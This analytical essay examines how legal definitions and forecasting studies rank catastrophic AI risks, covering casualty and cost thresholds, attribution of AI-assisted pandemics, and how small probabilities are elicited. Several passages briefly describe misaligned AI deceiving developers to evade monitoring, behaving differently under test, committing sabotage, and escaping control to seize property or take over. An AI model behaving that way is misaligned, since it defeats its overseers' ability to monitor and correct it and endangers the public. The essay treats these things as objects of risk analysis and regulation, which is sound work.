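The International Monetary Fund projected in 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, or roughly $500,000 for each of its 27 million deaths. An epidemic with the same ratio would cost $100 billion once it had killed about 200,000 people, so it would meet the Delphi study's cost threshold for a catastrophe long before it killed a million. Under every other definition in the table, it would meet the death threshold first. A larger version of NotPetya, which caused no known deaths, would qualify by its cost under every definition in the table.

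The next table applies three of the definitions to imaginary events.

| Event | California and New York | Wave 9 | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system acting alone does $10 billion in damage in one cyberattack | Yes | No | No |
| An AI system acting alone does $150 billion in damage in one cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker uses expert AI help to make a biological toxin and kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | No |
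| An attacker uses expert AI help to start an epidemic that kills 300,000 people and costs $150 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes, by cost |
| Criminals use AI in ten million separate frauds that cost $150 billion in total | No | No | Possibly |

Wave 9 and the Delphi study have the same damage threshold, so the $150 billion cyberattack counts in both. But the toxin attack counts only in Wave 9, because the Delphi study's casualty threshold is 20,000 times higher.

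This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next ten years carry an 8% chance of a cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage, a 10% chance of a biological attack that kills at least 50 people, and a 1% chance of a biological attack that starts an epidemic costing at least $100 billion. Biological misuse then ranks first under Wave 9's definition, at 10% against 8%, but cyber misuse ranks first under the Delphi definition, at 8% against about 1%.

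California's damage threshold is a hundred times lower than either of these, which should favour cyber misuse further. But the law counts only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. If the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack with more than $1 billion in damage is 60%, but the chance of one without such oversight is only 6%, cyber misuse ranks below biological misuse at 10%. So the 50 casualties and the $1 billion alone aren't enough to tell which risk the law will emphasise.

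Damage clauses can also cover some takeovers that kill nobody. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and seized $1 billion in property would meet California's threshold, but one that gained political power without taking or damaging much property would not.

### Comparing a yearly total with the legal threshold

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the $1 billion figure as a yardstick for cyber risk. For each kind of attack, it estimates the expected harm in a year as

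E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The difference between the totals with and without AI is the harm that AI adds. The model assumes that AI lets attackers try more often and, for all but the two most skilled of its five classes of attacker, succeed more often, but doesn't make each successful attack more harmful.

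The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The central estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to this cost. About $49.7 billion of the increase would come from simple crimes such as phishing and email fraud, and about $18.3 billion from more skilled criminals and governments.

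By this estimate, the added harm is 68 times California's damage threshold. To bring the harm down to $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to the model to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

However, the law counts the damage from one incident, while the model adds up the expected damage from all the attacks in a year. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from 100,000 frauds that cost $10,000 each, or from a 1% yearly chance of a single $100 billion attack. Only the large attack could be a catastrophe under California's law. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and uses $1 billion only to indicate the order of magnitude. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from crimes that would each cause far less than $1 billion in damage.

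The estimate is also very uncertain, because the researchers largely assumed the chances of success and the effects of restricting access, and they left out the help that AI gives defenders. Even if better defences cancelled out all the added harm from simple crimes, the other $18.3 billion would remain. The estimate is therefore good evidence that unrestricted access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, but it is little help in judging how likely a single disaster is.

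For biological misuse, the paper recommends counting casualties directly, which avoids converting deaths into dollars. It doesn't estimate the number of attempts or the average death toll because there have been so few real attacks. The scenarios it considers would kill huge numbers of people, while California's threshold is just over 50 casualties. A safety standard based only on those scenarios would miss many attacks that count as catastrophic under the law.

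### What companies can measure

Developers estimate a model's likely harm from tests of what it can do, because they can't run an experiment to find out how many people it will kill. California requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. They can put these summaries in a system card, where companies usually report a model's test results.

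*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how planning choices, such as the criteria for acceptable risk, determine which kinds of impact an organisation emphasises and which tools it uses. The available tools also influence the criteria, because companies find it easier to set a threshold for something they can test.

Cyber capability is the easiest to test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends testing models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. It proposes requiring developers to strengthen their safeguards once a model can complete the whole attack at least some of the time with a fixed amount of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while the earlier models in the comparison never did.

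OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability, which led to extra safeguards and a programme that gives trusted users special access. Mythos Preview did better on the test but crossed no cyber threshold at Anthropic, because Anthropic's policy didn't have one. Anthropic still restricted access to the model, though its thresholds didn't require it to. Ranking risks by the number of thresholds crossed would therefore show a cyber risk at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, even though Anthropic's model was better at cyberattacks.

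Biological capability is harder to measure. An attacker has to pass every stage of a project, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage. If AI raises the chance of passing an easy stage from 80% to 100%, the overall chance rises by a quarter, whereas raising the chance for a hard stage from 5% to 25% makes the overall chance five times as high. Many existing tests measure knowledge of the easier stages, and the best models already score near the maximum on them.

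Anthropic also ran trials that compared the plans people produced with and without its models. People with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so a gap of 0.03 is too small to show that the true effect was below the warning level. Doubling the quality of a plan also wouldn't necessarily double the number of people an attack would kill.

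Misalignment has no obvious equivalent of the 32-step attack. Developers can test whether a model can deceive people or avoid monitoring, but they also need to know whether it would choose to, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems applies when a model is trusted and capable enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument, based on several kinds of evidence, that their systems will not do this, but it doesn't set a test score.

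Company policies also address misalignment through thresholds for automated AI research, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control new systems. Faster progress is easier to measure than misalignment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a threshold of AI progress at least five times faster than its previous trend for at least three months. Anthropic's threshold includes progress at twice the previous rate, if the increase is plausibly due largely to automation. Neither threshold specifies a number of deaths, because faster research could lead to a takeover, a misuse disaster or better medicine.

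A company's thresholds can measure different things, so a list of the ones a model has crossed doesn't rank the risks. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to disasters on the scale of COVID-19, the one for misalignment to the odds of a later catastrophe, and the one for automated research to the speed of progress. A model that crosses the biological threshold but not the misalignment threshold isn't necessarily more likely to help cause a pandemic than to take part in a takeover.

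The laws cover misalignment more than the threshold of 50 casualties suggests. Developers in California must report any loss of control of a model that injures even one person. Even if nobody is hurt, they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, loss of control is one of the four risks for which companies must define measurable levels of capability, although each company decides how to define them.

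### Whether the legal thresholds are too low

The main argument for a low legal threshold is that governments can act early. AI-related incidents with dozens of casualties will probably happen before any with millions, and may reveal weaknesses that a larger attack could exploit. California requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours. California will publish yearly summaries of the incidents from 2027, and New York from 2028. If the laws applied only to disasters with a million deaths, officials might learn nothing until one occurred.

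A low threshold is also easier to apply in court, because hospital records and death certificates can establish that an attack harmed 51 people. Proof remains difficult before an incident, because California's definition covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the required scale but gives no percentage for "material". Two experts could agree that a model might help kill 51 people and still disagree about whether a 0.1% chance is enough for the law to apply.

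The objection to low thresholds is that they could draw effort away from the largest harms. Suppose a developer can fund only one of two safety projects. One would eliminate a 10% chance of a $2 billion cyberattack that kills nobody, and the other would eliminate a 0.1% chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. Both events are catastrophes under California's law, and the cyberattack is a hundred times as likely, so a developer who wanted to avoid as many of these catastrophes as possible would choose the cyberattack project. But the epidemic project would prevent 10,000 expected deaths.

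*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that simple crimes will account for 73% of the harm AI adds to cybercrime. A company that wanted to reduce that total as cheaply as possible might concentrate on phishing and email fraud, which do a lot of damage but would hardly ever cause mass deaths.

The objection is more convincing as a warning about how companies set priorities than as a reason to raise the legal threshold. An incident that kills a million people also passes a threshold of 50, so the law doesn't exclude large disasters if the model contributes in one of the listed ways. The law also allows developers to set several levels of capability, with stricter safeguards at the higher ones, but does little to make them do so. According to the same paper, California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework but not for failing to meet a common standard.

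The value of low thresholds in preventing the worst disasters also depends on the source of the risk. Filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons may prevent both an attack that kills sixty people and one that starts a pandemic. But fixing the faults behind small accidents with AI agents might do much less to prevent a takeover by a system that was hiding its aims.

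## Which risk is charged when AI helps cause a pandemic

Suppose a small group uses an AI system to design a virus. The system follows their instructions, the group makes and releases the virus, and a billion people die within a year. The death toll easily passes the threshold for a global catastrophe, but each study's attribution rule determines whether the event counts as a biological risk, an AI risk or both. That rule can change the ranking of risks as much as the casualty threshold can.

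### The same pandemics under three rules

This example uses invented probabilities for events that kill at least a million people by the end of 2050. Engineered pandemics have a 4% chance, and AI helps the attackers in half of them. Other misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks, has a 1% chance, and a takeover by misaligned AI has a 2.5% chance. For simplicity, at most one of these events can happen in the example.

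| AI-assisted pandemics count as | Engineered pathogens | AI misuse | Takeover | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens only | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| AI misuse only | 2% | 3% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Both | 4% | 3% | 2.5% | 9.5% |

Each way of counting AI-assisted pandemics produces a different ranking. Engineered pathogens rank first if these pandemics count only as a biological risk, and last if they count only as AI misuse. Counting them as both puts pathogens first and AI misuse second, but the sum of the risks is then two percentage points too high because these pandemics are counted twice.

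If pandemics that AI helps cause count only as AI misuse, engineered pathogens rank below AI takeover once AI helps cause more than 37.5% of engineered pandemics. If every biologist eventually used AI, the figure for engineered pathogens would drop to zero and that for AI misuse would rise to 5%, but the risk of a pandemic would be no lower.

### Where each study would count the pandemic

The table shows where the 2029 pandemic would probably count in six sets of forecasts.

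| Forecasts | Wording of the link to AI | Where the pandemic would probably count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI as a cause | Engineered pathogens, and perhaps AI |
| Wave 9 of the expert panel | "Directly caused by AI" | Unclear |
| Automated AI Risk Outlook | AI as "the proximate cause" | Human-caused epidemics, and perhaps AI |
| Delphi study | Harm "from" each risk | Two of the 24 risks |
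| Samotsvety | Every category that fits | AI and biological weapons |
| Metaculus | "Due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode" | Probably biotechnology |

The tournament's organisers asked about AI and engineered pathogens in separate surveys, so participants could count the same pandemic under both. Their nuclear questions had a more detailed rule, a but-for test. Nuclear weapons counted as a cause if the event would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the weapons' substantial involvement in the year before it. If the same test applied to AI, the 2029 pandemic would count as caused by AI only if the group had little chance of making the virus without it. Even then, the pandemic might not count if the AI had finished its part of the work in 2027, more than a year earlier.

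A but-for test is hard to apply when AI makes an already possible attack easier. If AI made successful attacks 1.4 times as common, the factor Hong and colleagues estimated for beginners' laboratory tasks, four of every 14 attacks would not have happened without it, but investigators might be unable to tell which four. If AI made attacks five times as common, four of every five would depend on it, but a strict test might still exclude all five because each had a 20% chance of happening without AI.

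The Forecasting Research Institute asked Wave 9's experts about catastrophes "directly caused by AI" but called them "AI-related" when it published the results. The first phrase seems to exclude an attack that people planned and carried out with AI's help, and the second seems to include it. For its AI forecasters, the institute used "the proximate cause", which suggests a single main cause. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute's earlier study of extinction, used "a proximate cause", which leaves room for human attackers as a second cause.

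In the Delphi study, a pandemic that AI helps cause could count under weapons and cyberattacks or under dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that AI help with a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both". They took their categories from an earlier review that put each documented risk in the most relevant category. That rule prevents double counting in a catalogue of risks, but not necessarily in forecasts of events. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts estimated the harm "from" one named risk at a time, so an expert who rated both categories could include the same pandemic in each.

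The average probabilities of catastrophe were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. If the two kinds of catastrophe never overlapped, the chance of at least one would be 42.5%. If every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks also counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5%. The study's results can't narrow this range because they don't include an estimate of the overlap.

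Samotsvety avoided this ambiguity by counting an event in every category it fitted. Their example was an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war, which would count under AI, biological weapons and World War III. They gave AI a 10% chance of causing more than a million deaths in at least one of the next ten years, and biological weapons a 2.2% chance. Since AI-invented bioweapons must be part of the 2.2%, they can make up at most about a fifth of the AI figure. That limit is rough, because six forecasters answered the AI question and three answered the one about biological weapons.

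Samotsvety's probabilities for all the listed disasters add up to about 98%, but the chance that at least one happens is lower because some of the disasters overlap. For example, the 12% for World War III is already included in the 23% for war in general.

The forecasters also disagreed about how to apply the rule. One assumed that wars fought with AI would count under AI, while another was unsure whether wars caused by AI counted. The first forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. They put the chance of AI causing a million deaths at 70% if superintelligence arrived in that time and 20% if it didn't, which comes to 40% overall. The estimates for AI ranged from 1% to 40%, and some of that spread may come from different ideas about what to include.

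### What people ordinarily mean by "cause"

When a question uses the word "cause" without defining it, people answer using common sense, and their judgments depend heavily on who made the decisions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants stories in which a person and an AI system both contributed to a theft from bank accounts. Participants rated the causal role of each from 0 to 100.

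| Story | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The person asks the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 |

In the first story, participants blamed the person more than the AI, even though the AI carried out the theft. But their estimates of how likely the theft would have been without the person and without the AI did not differ significantly. A but-for test would therefore treat the two about equally, while ordinary people would blame the person more.

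By this standard, the 2029 pandemic would count mainly as a human attack. It would count mainly as an AI catastrophe if people had asked only for medical research and the AI had decided to release a virus. Forecasters may reason differently about a billion deaths than these participants did about a theft, but the results suggest that the word "cause", left undefined, favours counting misuse as a human attack.

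The answer also depends on whom a question mentions. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants rated the user's causal role lower but not the AI's. The table's ratings for the person and the AI add up to more than 100, so participants did not treat causation as a fixed amount to divide between the two. A forecaster could reasonably count the same pandemic in full under both AI and biology unless the question ruled that out.

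### Why more pandemics may belong to takeover at high thresholds

An AI system that tried to take over might use a pathogen as a weapon. Suppose that two-thirds of the takeovers in the earlier worked example of reversed rankings kill people with an engineered pandemic.

| Threshold | Pandemics people start with AI's help | Pandemics in a takeover | Other takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 3% | 0.67% | 0.33% |
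| 10% of humanity | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extinction | 0.003% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If we classify events by attacker, takeover ranks second at a million deaths and first at the two higher thresholds, as before. If we classify them by weapon, pandemics rank first at all three. Takeovers then account for 18% of the pandemic risk at a million deaths, 57% at a tenth of humanity and almost all of it at extinction, so the choice of rule matters more as the threshold rises.

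Tournament forecasters had pathogens in mind when they estimated the risk from AI. Hadshar lists bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains among the ways they thought AI could cause a catastrophe or extinction. One team reported that many of its members had mentioned a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Another team doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could make and spread a pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity, especially without the intended victims' cooperation.

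McCaslin and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of extinction from AI. For eight superforecasters, one of the most informative questions was whether extinction-level pathogens would be feasible. It scored 1.37% of the maximum possible value, about five times as much as the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites. They evidently saw pathogens as relevant to the risk from AI, although the question doesn't show whether they expected people or AI systems to use them.

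Superforecasters in the tournament probably counted many AI-made pandemics under AI alone. Their median forecasts for extinction were 0.38% from AI and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. If they had counted AI-made pandemics under both, those pandemics could make up at most a thirty-eighth of the AI risk. That seems low, given that many forecasters mentioned them. But the two forecasts come from separate surveys and may be inconsistent.

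Extinction may also require an attacker who continues the attack after most people are dead. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that none of the AI-initiated extinction scenarios RAND's team studied "could happen by accident". An AI-initiated pandemic of that kind would be part of a takeover or a deliberate attack by AI. A human group seeking extinction could still use AI to cause it, so an extinction-level pandemic is not necessarily a case of misalignment.

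### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

Wave 9's experts also forecast the chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. With rapid AI progress, the median forecast was 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each expert's AI forecast by their forecast for any cause and took the median. By this measure, AI accounts for about 67% of total catastrophic risk this century if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

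Most of the difference between the two scenarios comes from AI. With slow progress, the median AI forecast is 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%, which leaves about 5% for other causes, the same as with rapid progress. This comparison is approximate, because the median share may differ from the share calculated from two medians.

Experts who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a smaller share to AI disagreed and considered the main non-AI threats substantial risks in their own right.

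The first argument relies on a broad attribution rule. If AI's involvement is enough, the share attributed to AI will approach 100% as people use it for more things, even if it makes none of them more dangerous. Such a rule also fits poorly with a question about catastrophes "directly caused by AI". The second argument is stronger for a war that would have happened anyway than for a pandemic that attackers could not have started without AI.

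Two experts could agree on the probability of every event and still attribute different shares of the risk to AI. Suppose both expect a 6% chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe on their own initiative, a 4% chance that people cause one with AI's help and a 5% chance of one without AI. If at most one of these happens, the total risk is 15%. An expert who counts misuse as AI risk attributes 67% of that total to AI, while one who excludes it attributes 40%.

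Shares from other forecasts also vary. The next table shows shares calculated by dividing the Forecasting Research Institute's published medians, with no assumption about the speed of AI progress.

| Forecast of a catastrophe | From AI | From any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 9 experts, by 2050 | 2% | 4.2% | 48% |
| Wave 9 experts, by 2100 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| AI models, by 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% |
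| AI models, by 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |
| AI models, by 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that AI would be responsible for a global catastrophe if one happened. In June 2026, they gave 25%. The phrase "failure-mode" may explain part of the gap between Metaculus and the other forecasts, because an AI system that helps an attacker exactly as instructed has not obviously failed, unless the failure of its safeguards counts.

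### How to avoid double counting

A forecasting question that covers AI-assisted pandemics needs to settle several points:

- How much AI must have contributed. For example, AI might count as a cause if the attack would have been less than half as likely without it.
- What "without AI" means. One Samotsvety forecaster thought narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could make new kinds of biological attack possible. Removing chatbots from the comparison would leave such systems in place.
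- How long before the deaths AI's contribution can have taken place.
- Whether the event counts by weapon or by who decided to cause harm, and what happens if an AI system tricks a person into releasing a pathogen.
- Whether an event can count in more than one category. If it can, forecasters also need to estimate the overlap before anyone adds the categories together.
- Who decides when the evidence is disputed. The tournament's nuclear questions left such cases to a panel of experts.

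Forecasters could also estimate separate probabilities for pandemics started by people without decisive help from AI, by people with such help, by AI systems on their own initiative, and by accidental releases. If each pandemic belongs to only one group, and the forecasts concern the deadliest pandemic by a given date, the four probabilities add up to the total. Readers could then combine them by weapon or by attacker without double counting.

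## How reliable the rankings are at each threshold

Even with clear rules for counting events, a ranking depends on how well forecasters can express very small probabilities. Someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely might write either 1% or one in a million without feeling much difference. This could matter a lot at the extinction threshold, where the superforecasters' median for every individual source is below 1%, but it hardly matters at a threshold of fifty deaths, where typical forecasts for AI are between 35% and 70%.

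### The public's answers in two formats

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates the tournament's extinction questions. Their median answers, given as percentages, were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then asked the same people again, after showing them ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time respondents filled in the X in "1 in X".

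| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change had more effect. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes a follow-up without the lowest examples, in which several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was tiny, in which case 1 in 30 million is no more a considered estimate than 2%.

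Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but researchers can use similar questions with known answers to test which format produces the most accurate low probabilities.

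As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. The effect on them is probably smaller, since superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and many experts had already settled on a view. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would reduce estimates 600-fold, taking the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI down to about 0.0006%.

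### Whether the format could produce a reversal

A format that makes people overstate small risks doesn't necessarily change the order of those risks. Suppose a person who would settle on a probability p after careful thought reports f(p) instead, where f rises whenever p does. If f is the same for every source, anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear war will still report a higher number for AI. The medians will also keep their order at every threshold, because the middle answer for each source stays in the middle. The distortion can still change the size of the gaps between sources and the order of the means.

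The public's answers look roughly like a distortion of this kind. AI's probability was 40% of the total in the first format and 50% in the second, even though AI's probability and the total were both more than half a million times lower in the second. This compares AI only with the total, so the probabilities for nuclear war or pathogens might have fallen by a different factor.

Rounding is more likely to hide a reversal in the rankings than to create one. If people are reluctant to write anything below 1%, a source with a 0.5% chance of causing extinction will tie with one that has a 0.01% chance.

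A false reversal requires a distortion that favours one source of risk at one threshold, which published estimates could introduce. Karger recalls an exchange in the tournament in which an expert relied on Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that it was one philosopher's opinion. Ord puts the odds of existential catastrophe from AI at a hundred times those from nuclear war. Forecasters who relied on his odds would have raised their probability of extinction from AI, but would have had no similar number to copy for the death of a tenth of humanity.

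The superforecasters' median probability of extinction is five times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, so a fivefold bias towards AI would erase its lead. A bias of that size is small compared with the effect of the format on the public. But the superforecasters' figure for AI is only a twenty-sixth of Ord's, and they gave reasons for the order that don't depend on Ord, such as the chance that remote islands would survive a nuclear winter. The comparison between AI and engineered pathogens is more vulnerable to bias, because participants forecast the two in separate surveys and discussed only AI at length.

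### Zeros and the choice of average

The institute reports medians, but a researcher could also use the mean or the geometric mean, which multiplies n forecasts together and takes the nth root. In this invented example, three people forecast two sources of risk.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Second forecaster | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Third forecaster | 10% | 1% |
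| Median | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Mean | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean | 0.06% | 0.2% |

A ranks first by the median and the mean, and B ranks first by the geometric mean. If the second forecaster lowered their estimate for A to 0.05%, B would also rank first by the median, but A's mean would still be more than eight times B's. A's mean comes mostly from the third forecaster's 10%, and its geometric mean is low because of the first forecaster's 0.0001%. If the first forecaster had answered zero, A's geometric mean would be zero regardless of the other two estimates.

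Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of the tournament's 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 (4.29%) were exactly zero, as were 10 of the 161 for nuclear war (6.21%). Superforecasters gave 14 of these 17 zeros. Grilo supposes these forecasters meant that the risk was astronomically low, and left the zeros out of the averages. The next table shows the remaining forecasts by superforecasters and experts together, converted to a yearly risk.

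| Yearly risk of extinction | AI | Nuclear war | AI divided by nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 11 million | 0.13 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.0009% | 5.8 |
| Median | 0.013% | 0.0013% | 10 |
| Mean | 0.12% | 0.021% | 5.8 |
| 95th percentile | 0.59% | 0.052% | 11 |

AI is well ahead by all three averages. Leaving out the zero forecasts didn't create this lead. AI's geometric mean is roughly six times that of nuclear war without the zeros, and nearly eight times if each zero is replaced with 1 in 10 trillion a year (about the smallest non-zero forecast for AI), because nuclear war had more zeros.

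Nuclear war ranks above AI only at the 5th percentile of the extinction forecasts, where its probability is about seven times as high, and only because forecasts of zero are left out. If they were included, the 5th percentile would be zero for nuclear war, since more than 5% of its forecasts were zero, and very slightly above zero for AI. Among the non-zero forecasts, people disagreed far more about AI. The 95th percentile for AI is 489,000 times the 5th, compared with about 5,800 times for nuclear war.

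Grilo analysed only extinction. At the threshold of a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' median was 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI, a ratio of less than two to one. If the AI forecasts were more spread out at this threshold too, a few very high answers could give AI the higher mean at both thresholds, and the ranking would no longer reverse. The choice of average may therefore affect the ranking more at a tenth of humanity than at extinction, because the ratio between the two medians is smaller, even though extinction probabilities are harder to estimate.

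### People who were good at predicting other forecasters

For forecasts to 2100, participants earned higher scores the better they predicted each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues had recommended in 2022. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group. For AI by 2100, the medians were:

| Group | More than 10% of humanity | Extinction | Ratio |
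|---|---|---|---|
| All 88 superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Top 16 superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |
| All AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Top 5 AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |

The top superforecasters gave nearly the same probability as the rest of their group for the death of a tenth of humanity, but less than a quarter of the group's probability for extinction. Their main disagreement was therefore about whether an AI catastrophe would go on to kill everyone. The top AI experts gave much lower probabilities than other AI experts at both thresholds, and the difference was again larger for extinction.

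The top superforecasters' 0.088% for extinction from AI can't fairly be compared with the whole group's 0.074% for nuclear weapons, because people with high scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk in general. If the top group's nuclear forecast were lower by the same factor as its AI forecast, it would be about 0.017%, and AI would be about five times as likely to cause extinction.

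There are two reasons not to give the top fifth much extra weight. First, the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they predicted each other better, and as a small community that often discusses forecasts, they might have known each other's views already. Second, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, which would have lowered their scores even if they were right about AI.

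That mistake doesn't fully explain the low extinction figure. If high scorers had assumed that others thought as they did, their own forecasts should have been close to 0.38% and 3%, the medians they were predicting. The top superforecasters' median was well below both. But with only 16 people and widely spread answers, a few different participants might have changed that median considerably.

Superforecasters and experts also disagreed proportionally more at the higher threshold. Experts put the chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 20%, about twice the superforecasters' 9%. They put the chance of extinction at 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%. For AI risks alone, the ratio rose less, from 5.6 to 8. The gap in percentage points was smaller for extinction, mainly because both groups gave it a low probability.

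### The 2025 check on the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities forecasters had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
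| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH between 2021 and 2023. By the second year the researchers had adjusted their forecasts, but the superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

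The experts' faster expectations made them less accurate than the superforecasters on carbon removal. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Such errors help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall, even though the experts were more accurate on AI.

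Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but still did not beat the rule that continued the trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. The rules are useless for ranking extinction risks, since assuming that nothing will change gives every source a risk of zero.

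The errors about AI suggest that dangerous systems could arrive sooner than the superforecasters expected, which is a reason to raise their estimates of AI risk for 2100. As with the follow-up survey's assumption of artificial general intelligence by 2070, doubling those estimates would be enough to put AI ahead of nuclear weapons at both thresholds. The check therefore casts more doubt on the reversal between AI and nuclear weapons than on AI's position at the top of the extinction ranking.

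The tests are still indirect evidence because they measured what AI systems can do, while the chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether people keep control of those systems and what attackers do. In the tournament, participants' short-range accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of risk by 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, so the early questions could show little about whether they were right. Karger suggests that an exponential curve may look almost flat at first.

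More results will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, that would be strong evidence that the superforecasters were wrong about timing, but it wouldn't show how many people such systems might kill.

### What a low threshold can test

A threshold of fifty deaths avoids many of these difficulties because forecasters can find out fairly soon whether they were right. Suppose one group gives an event a probability p and another gives it a lower probability q. If the event doesn't happen, the result favours the second group by a factor of

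(1 − q) / (1 − p).

Applied to forecasts about AI, the formula shows how much less researchers learn when a rarer event fails to happen:

| Event | Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Evidence for the lower forecast if the event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Wave 9 experts, 62% | Public, 35% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | AI experts, 12% | Superforecasters, 2.13% | 1.1 to 1 |
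| Extinction by 2100 | AI experts, 3% | Superforecasters, 0.38% | 1.03 to 1 |

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be almost no evidence about which group judged the risk of extinction better. The outcome of a single question at the lowest threshold gives modest evidence, and researchers can ask many similar questions with earlier dates.

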